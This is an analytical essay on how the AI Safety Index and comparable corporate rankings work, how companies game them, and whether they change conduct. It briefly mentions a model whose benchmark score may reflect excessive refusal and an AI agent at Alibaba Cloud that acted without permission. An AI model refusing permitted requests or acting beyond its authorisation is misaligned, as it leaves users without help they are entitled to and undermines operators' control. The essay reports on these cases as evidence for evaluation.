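Giving benchmarks more weight would not solve this problem, because they have faults too. AIR-Bench contains only improper requests, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing them all. Z.ai's model scored highest on AIR-Bench but only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. All the other models scored at least 0.75. The Z.ai model's success on AIR-Bench may therefore be partly due to excessive caution.

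The Future of Life Institute also gave its reviewers inconsistent figures. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on the social bias test, one of the five HELM Safety tests. The table lists its average as 0.87, which is the average of the other four tests. With the zero included, it would be 0.70. Leaving the zero out may well be correct, because a model that guessed would get some answers right, so the scoring software probably failed to read the model's answers. But the institute doesn't tell readers or reviewers that the average covers only four tests. On AIR-Bench, the same model scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in all four areas of risk, but its average is listed as 0.77, which is impossible if the average covers those areas.

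Meta has no benchmark results, so reviewers had to grade it on five of the nine indicators in current harms. Alibaba Cloud is missing a result for one of the six tests on the CAIS dashboard, which measures resistance to malicious instructions and on which most other models did poorly. If Alibaba's model had done as badly on that test as DeepSeek's, its average would have been about 62 instead of 56 (higher is worse), and it would have ranked behind DeepSeek.

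One company's row can also combine results from several models. For xAI, the institute looked at risk tests of Grok 4.1, safeguards for Grok 4.2 and benchmarks of Grok 4.3. This is hard to avoid when companies release models so often, but a weakness in one version may not exist in the next.

Two of the indicators conflict when a company publishes a model's weights. Publication counts against the company on protection of safeguards, because anyone can then retrain the model to remove them, but it counts in the company's favour on privacy, because customers can run the model on their own computers without sending their data to anyone. Both judgements are sensible, and a reviewer has to decide which matters more. The institute should tell reviewers about the overlap so that they consider both effects.

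### What outsiders cannot see

Incidents are more direct evidence of harm, but they count only if someone notices them. The first incident that the Future of Life Institute lists for Anthropic is an espionage campaign in which, according to the company, hackers backed by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. The public knows about the campaign because Anthropic detected and disclosed it. A developer that never looked for such misuse would have a cleaner record. The institute partly corrects for this by also grading how a company responded. For example, reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission.

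Some important conduct leaves no public evidence. If thieves copied the weights of an advanced model, they could run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights may matter more than most of what the index scores. The institute can't see what companies spend on this protection, so it looks at how they assess the cyber risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company can accurately measure how well its model hacks into computers and still protect its own computers badly.

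The institute admits that safety culture, meaning whether employees take risks seriously when nobody is checking, is also hard to measure. The whistleblowing indicators cover part of it, but an absence of complaints can mean either that employees have nothing to report or that they are afraid to speak up.

An auditor with access to a company's systems could answer some of these questions. Until outsiders have that access, a publisher can at least put a list of the subjects it could not assess next to each company's grade. A reader who sees only "C+" may assume someone has checked how well the company protects its models.

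### Is a campaigning organisation a fair judge?

The worry about the AI Safety Index is what its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for, whereas critics of the tobacco index worried about who paid for it. On its home page, the institute promotes the index alongside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration and invites visitors to "take action". When the July results came out, Axios quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

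These views affect what companies earn credit for. On one indicator, companies earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But a company's position on the ban doesn't necessarily show how well it manages its own risks.

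Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. This indicator has a better rationale, because the answers become public and some reveal practices that readers could not otherwise learn about. But a company that published the same information on its own website without answering the survey would not get this credit.

Neither indicator can change the result much. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, raising one of them from an F to an A+ would add about 0.07 (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6) to the company's overall score. Raising both would add about 0.14, which is less than any of the gaps between the top five companies. Z.ai's chief executive has signed the statement, but no other company's corporate leadership has. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed.

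However, the two indicators could have put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, because the companies' scores differ by only 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither.

The institute's priorities affect the grades more through the existential safety domain, which makes up a sixth of the score. Without that domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-, and the headline that no company scored above a C+ would be wrong. Someone who considers human extinction from AI very unlikely could reasonably prefer the higher grade. But several of the companies' own leaders have warned of catastrophic risks, so it is fair to ask what those companies plan to do about them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%.

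The grading standards also favour companies that support regulation. To get an A for information sharing, a company has to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, including in legislation. A company that opposes a bill because it is badly written could lose credit unless reviewers consider its arguments.

The main protection against bias is that reviewers grade the companies, rather than the institute itself. The institute publishes the evidence they used and says they have no conflicts of interest. But it chose the reviewers, and several have taken strong public positions. Revanur's organisation campaigns for regulation. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him as calling companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, and experts who study a danger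 often become worried about it. But if most reviewers shared that worry, the panel would be a poor test of whether the grades depend on it.

The institute could test whether reviewers' views on extreme risks affect the ranking by adding two or three qualified reviewers who think those risks are remote and publishing their average grades separately. If both groups put the companies in roughly the same order, accusations of bias would be much less convincing. The institute could also keep the survey and the superintelligence statement in its evidence sheets without giving credit for either. This would lose very little information, and companies could no longer complain that they earn points for agreeing with the publisher.

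## Do rankings change what companies do?

A ranking has an effect if companies act differently than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so researchers compare ranked companies with similar unranked ones.

### Why a rising score proves little

Suppose Halden Tobacco, the invented cigarette maker, scores 20 out of 100 in one edition of an index and 26 in the next. The ranking may not have caused the rise. The publisher may have changed the questions, or a new law may have forced Halden to improve. The rise could also be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually low or high score to be followed by a more ordinary one. A score of 20 probably reflects bad conduct and some bad luck, such as researchers overlooking a policy, and the same bad luck is unlikely to happen twice.

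If *m* is the average score and *r* is the correlation between two editions when no company changes its conduct, Halden's expected score in the second edition is

m + r × (first score − m)

If scores average 50 in both editions of a ranking and the correlation between editions is 0.8, a company that scored 20 in the first has an expected score of 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50), or 26, in the second. Luck alone would explain that rise. Companies at the bottom gain most from this effect, so a publisher that cites their improvement as proof of its influence may be taking credit for a rise that happened by chance.

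A comparison group removes much of the problem. If ranked companies cut their average emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, while similar unranked companies cut theirs from 100 to 88, the estimated effect of the ranking is

(80 − 100) − (88 − 100) = −8 tonnes

Comparing ranked and unranked companies shows the ranking's effect only if both groups would have made the same cuts without it. That is unlikely if companies volunteer for the ranking or the publisher picks the worst offenders.

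### Polluters with bad ratings

KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies for socially minded investors, happened to create a good comparison group when it extended its ratings to about 1,000 of the largest listed American companies in 2001 and about 2,000 smaller ones in 2003. It chose them by size, so a company could not get itself rated, or avoid being rated, by changing how much it polluted.

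Chatterji and Toffel studied this expansion in *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). They expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Newly rated companies with poor environmental ratings did tend to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or companies with better ratings.

The researchers measured pollution, which is better evidence than a rise in a company's score. Companies report their own emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency, but the law requires these reports, and the agency inspects sites and can fine violators.

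Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether a company also reacts when KLD rates more of its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and compared each with itself over time, allowing for changes in its size and general trends. On average, a company's emissions were 6.6% lower for each additional percentage point of its competitors that were rated. The table shows how the response varied.

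| Company's own rating | Light regulation | Heavy regulation | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | Lower emissions |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| None | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | No clear change |

Poorly rated companies, the ones a ranking is most meant to shame, responded to their competitors' ratings only in heavily regulated or highly competitive industries. Publicity may therefore work best on companies that regulators already watch or whose customers can easily leave. In heavily regulated industries, even unrated companies cut emissions, perhaps because they expected KLD to rate them next.

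The direction of these results is more believable than their size. One of the study's estimates implies that companies with a poor rating cut their emissions by 83% relative to unrated ones, which is too large to take literally. The logarithmic scale may partly explain this, because it exaggerates the change when a company goes from a little pollution to none. Only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations involve a company with a poor rating, and the table splits these into still smaller groups. Sharkey and Bromley call the differences between industries preliminary. KLD listed companies' strengths and concerns but didn't rank the companies, so a ranking might have a different effect.

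### Can a good rating do harm?

In the early 1990s KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and companies below the threshold did not respond. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the cut, because the gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the rating.

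Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared the attention. Most investors then believed that a company should maximise its value to shareholders, and they could take a reputation for generosity as a sign that it was wasting their money. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, but they were slower to do so than the companies were to cut their giving.

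The generous companies' average giving fell to about the level that earned the rating, so another possible explanation is that some managers learned how little they needed to give. A publisher could reduce the temptation to give only the minimum by awarding points on a continuous scale instead of setting a single pass mark, but this would not help if Lewis and Carlos are right about investors.

Good marks may also be less informative than bad ones. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies for which KLD listed more environmental concerns had slightly more pollution and regulatory violations in later years. The strengths KLD listed did not accurately predict either.

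### Did the medicine index improve access to medicine?

Researchers can't easily repeat the KLD studies on the main health and AI rankings, because those rankings cover nearly all the leading companies in their fields and leave few similar unranked companies for comparison. The Access to Medicine Index, for example, covers 20 of the world's largest drug companies.

The Access to Medicine Foundation, which publishes the Access to Medicine Index, says its publications have "triggered and tracked substantial changes", and notes that by 2022 every company in the index had set goals for access to medicine. It is much harder to prove that the index caused such changes than to track them. Technopolis Group (2016), a consultancy, investigated this by interviewing outside observers and people at ranked and unranked companies. It concluded that the index had sped up existing work and inspired new activities.

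Company staff are well placed to know why a programme began, so these interviews are useful evidence. But staff may give a ranking too much credit when they know its publisher will read their answers. In its account of the evaluation, the Access to Medicine Foundation acknowledges that it was hard to separate the index's effect from other influences on drug companies.

In *Corporate accountability in global health governance?*, Milsom and Dumont-Leblond (2024) point to a lack of evidence that the index has improved access to medicines in poorer countries. They also criticise its data, its low standards and the narrow range of conduct it covers. Their view is compatible with Technopolis's, because a company could start a programme to improve its rank without reaching many patients.

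*A case study of the Access to Medicine Index*, a 2025 policy brief by David McCoy and Penelope Milsom, explains that the index assumes a better reputation gives a drug company an advantage over its competitors. This assumption is doubtful when the patients who would benefit can't afford the company's products. *Pharmaceutical Industry's Medicine Access Efforts Stall in Poor Nations, Watchdog Finds* (Anderson, 2024) reports that the latest index found minimal progress since the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress might have been even slower without the index, so this finding doesn't settle whether the index changes what companies do.

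### How law schools learned to play the rankings

People often change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it, which sociologists call *reactivity*. Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland studied it in American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. Most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and many spent heavily on improving it.

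The schools condemned the ranking at first, but applicants and employers used it, so a school that ignored it risked losing both. As a result, according to Sharkey and Bromley, schools turned to activities that would raise their rank, even where the benefit to students was less clear.

For example, a law school can raise its average test score by admitting lower-scoring students as transfers, because the ranking doesn't count transfer students' scores. Suppose a school has 180 first-year students with an average score of 165 and 20 with an average of 150, so its overall average is 163.5. If it rejects those 20 and admits them a year later from other schools, its average rises to 165. The same 200 people graduate, but 20 of them have had to change schools.

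A company's score can rise without any benefit to the public, so it helps to distinguish three responses to a ranking. The first is a real improvement. Sharkey and Bromley give examples of how factories cut emissions, including a chemicals company whose supervisors checked for leaks every four hours. They don't attribute those checks to a rating, but such a change would protect people whatever the company's motive.

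A company can also move effort from unscored work to scored work, as the law schools did with admissions. Researchers can check for this by looking at closely related conduct that the ranking does not score. If a law school's first-year test scores rise while it takes many more transfer students with low scores, it has probably not become more selective.

The easiest way for companies to respond to a ranking is to improve their reporting, which is sometimes useful. After the 2021 nutrition index, six food companies began to use a government-endorsed standard to report their sales of healthier products. Readers could then hold them to a clearer definition of "healthier", but the average rating of the industry's products barely changed.

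### Have AI developers become more open?

The clearest evidence that rankings influence AI developers comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 in the second edition, when developers first submitted their own reports. Those reports gave new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Without that information, the average score would have been about 41.

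Most of the rise therefore came from disclosures that developers made in response to the index. The comparison is rough, because the second edition covered 14 developers and the first covered ten. But it's hard to think of another reason so many developers would answer the same 100 questions at the same time. This is good evidence that a ranking can get companies to publish information, but it doesn't show that they made their models safer.

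Whether the effect lasted is less clear, because the average fell back to about 41 in the third edition. Stricter questions and a different set of companies may explain some of the fall. But companies that had become more open in general should have done fairly well on new questions, so some had probably learned only to answer the old ones.

The evidence that the AI Safety Index changes what companies do is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He also noted that more than half of them had answered it, after little or no interest at first, and said, "It shows that they care." He may have heard about these discussions from people at the companies, but he has an interest in believing that the index works. Answering the survey earns companies credit in the index, and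 the share that answered fell slightly in the latest edition.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the institute asked companies for theirs. The institute may well have influenced that decision, but by the time the December 2025 grades came out, Anthropic had already promised to publish the policy, and California's new whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026. Legal deadlines may also explain why five companies published fuller safety frameworks.

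Lawsuits could also explain why a company improves. Cumming reported that reviewers recommended in December 2025 that OpenAI do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. If OpenAI has since improved, it may have been responding to the families suing it rather than to the reviewers.

The institute could test its influence with a small experiment. Its July 2026 report gives the nine companies 30 recommendations. For the next edition, it could draw up a similar list, publish a random half, and seal the rest until the edition after that. If companies adopted more of the published recommendations than the sealed ones, publication was probably the reason. The institute would be withholding safety advice for six months, so it should exclude urgent recommendations from the experiment.

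### Why did four developers weaken their pledges to pause?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by weakening or dropping their promises to pause development when it neared certain danger limits.

The main reason companies give for weakening their safety pledges is competition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The institute found that some other weakened pledges also depend on what competitors do.

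Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But none has committed to stopping first. They want several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under the same terms, which outsiders can verify.

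The companies are right that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may build the same dangerous system a few months later. But they already had competitors when they made their original promises, so competition explains the retreat without fully excusing it. The newer proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had broken such a promise.

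The retreat did the four companies very little harm in the ranking. Anthropic stayed first, the top three companies' scores each changed by 0.07 or less, and Meta rose two places. Four of the five companies below them had no published framework to weaken. Because the leaders retreated together, none of them lost its place to a rival that had kept its commitments.

The index may still have some influence, since the companies might have dropped their pledges sooner without it. But their dropping them fits Chatterji and Toffel's expectation that companies respond most when improvement is cheap. A factory can fix a leak for very little money, while an AI developer that paused for a long time could lose its customers, investors and best researchers, which would hurt it much more than a lower grade.

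Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also dropped their bans on military work. This is weaker evidence about the index's influence, because the index had no indicator for military work until its July 2026 edition.

### Publicity and arguments with the referee

A company with a good rank can advertise it. Tobacco Tactics reports that tobacco companies use indexes and awards in their publicity. It also cites a leaked 2014 plan in which Philip Morris International hoped to use arguments about harm reduction to become a "trusted and indispensable partner". The plan shows that the company wanted to be seen as respectable for reasons beyond selling safer products. It predates the Tobacco Transformation Index, though, so it isn't evidence of how the company used its second-place rank.

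A company with a bad rank can criticise the method instead of changing its conduct. Mistral, which came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. It added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection about open models is reasonable for indicators on safeguards that users can remove. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a developer can publish its models and still have a good whistleblowing policy.

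### Do rankings help or delay regulation?

A ranking could delay regulation if it persuades politicians that companies are already improving. Milsom and Dumont-Leblond argue that the medicine index may weaken efforts to regulate drug companies, and so work against the public interest. This risk is greatest when the publisher sets low standards, because governments then see companies earn high scores for modest efforts. Edwards and colleagues make a similar argument about the respectability that tobacco companies gain from new products.

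A ranking can also show how badly voluntary action has worked. The nutrition index's publisher uses its results to call for mandatory rules, and the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws since the institute published its first index in December 2024. The index didn't prevent those laws, but there is little evidence that it helped to pass them.

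Sharkey and Bromley found that companies with poor ratings responded to rated competitors where regulation was heavy but not where it was light, which suggests that rankings and regulation work well together. Politicians who treat a ranking as a substitute for regulation may therefore make the ranking less effective. A publisher can reduce this risk by stating which of its standards it thinks should be law and by scoring how companies lobby on them.

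### Making a ranking harder to game

Audits are the most direct defence against false or exaggerated claims. A publisher could give half the points for an internal practice when a company describes it, and the other half once an outside auditor has checked it. This would reward AI developers for following their safety frameworks as well as for writing them. The cost falls mostly on the companies, so small developers would be at a disadvantage unless the publisher or a donor helped to pay. Companies also tend to choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

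A publisher doesn't have to check everything. Suppose an exaggerated claim earns Halden *g* points if nobody checks it and costs a penalty of *P* points if somebody does. If the chance of a check is *q*, exaggerating doesn't pay when

q × P > (1 − q) × g

If a claim is worth half a point and the publisher checks one claim in five at random, a penalty of more than 2 points is enough to make a false claim lose points on average. Sharkey and Bromley cite a study of water pollution in which fines for a few companies led to a disproportionate fall in pollution across the state, because other companies saw that the regulator was strict. But mistakes do more harm when the penalty is large, so companies would need a way to appeal.

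Companies find it harder to prepare for unannounced checks. Researchers can buy products in shops, look for banned advertisements or test a public AI model. These checks cost less than a full audit and don't need the company's cooperation, but they miss internal decisions. Researchers also have to repeat them in enough places to avoid judging a company by one bad shop or unlucky test.

Another defence is to score outcomes, such as emissions or the share of sales that comes from healthier food. A company can't improve these figures just by writing a better policy. However, outcomes depend partly on customers, competitors and luck, so they fit the control rule less well, and they can take years to appear. Companies can also game them. A cigarette maker can improve its sales ratio by selling off a brand, and an AI developer can reduce its number of known incidents by not looking for them.

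Finally, a publisher can change some of the indicators. Suppose an AI index keeps 25 indicators fixed and publishes a list of 24 more, then draws 12 of those at random after the evidence cut-off. A company can't know which 12 will count, so it has a reason to work on all 24. The publisher can still compare editions using the fixed indicators, but it has to either collect evidence on all 49 or rush to research the 12 it draws. Companies will also complain when the draw goes against them. If the publisher finds a loophole like the one for transfer students, it should close it at once by counting everyone, instead of waiting for the indicator to leave the list.
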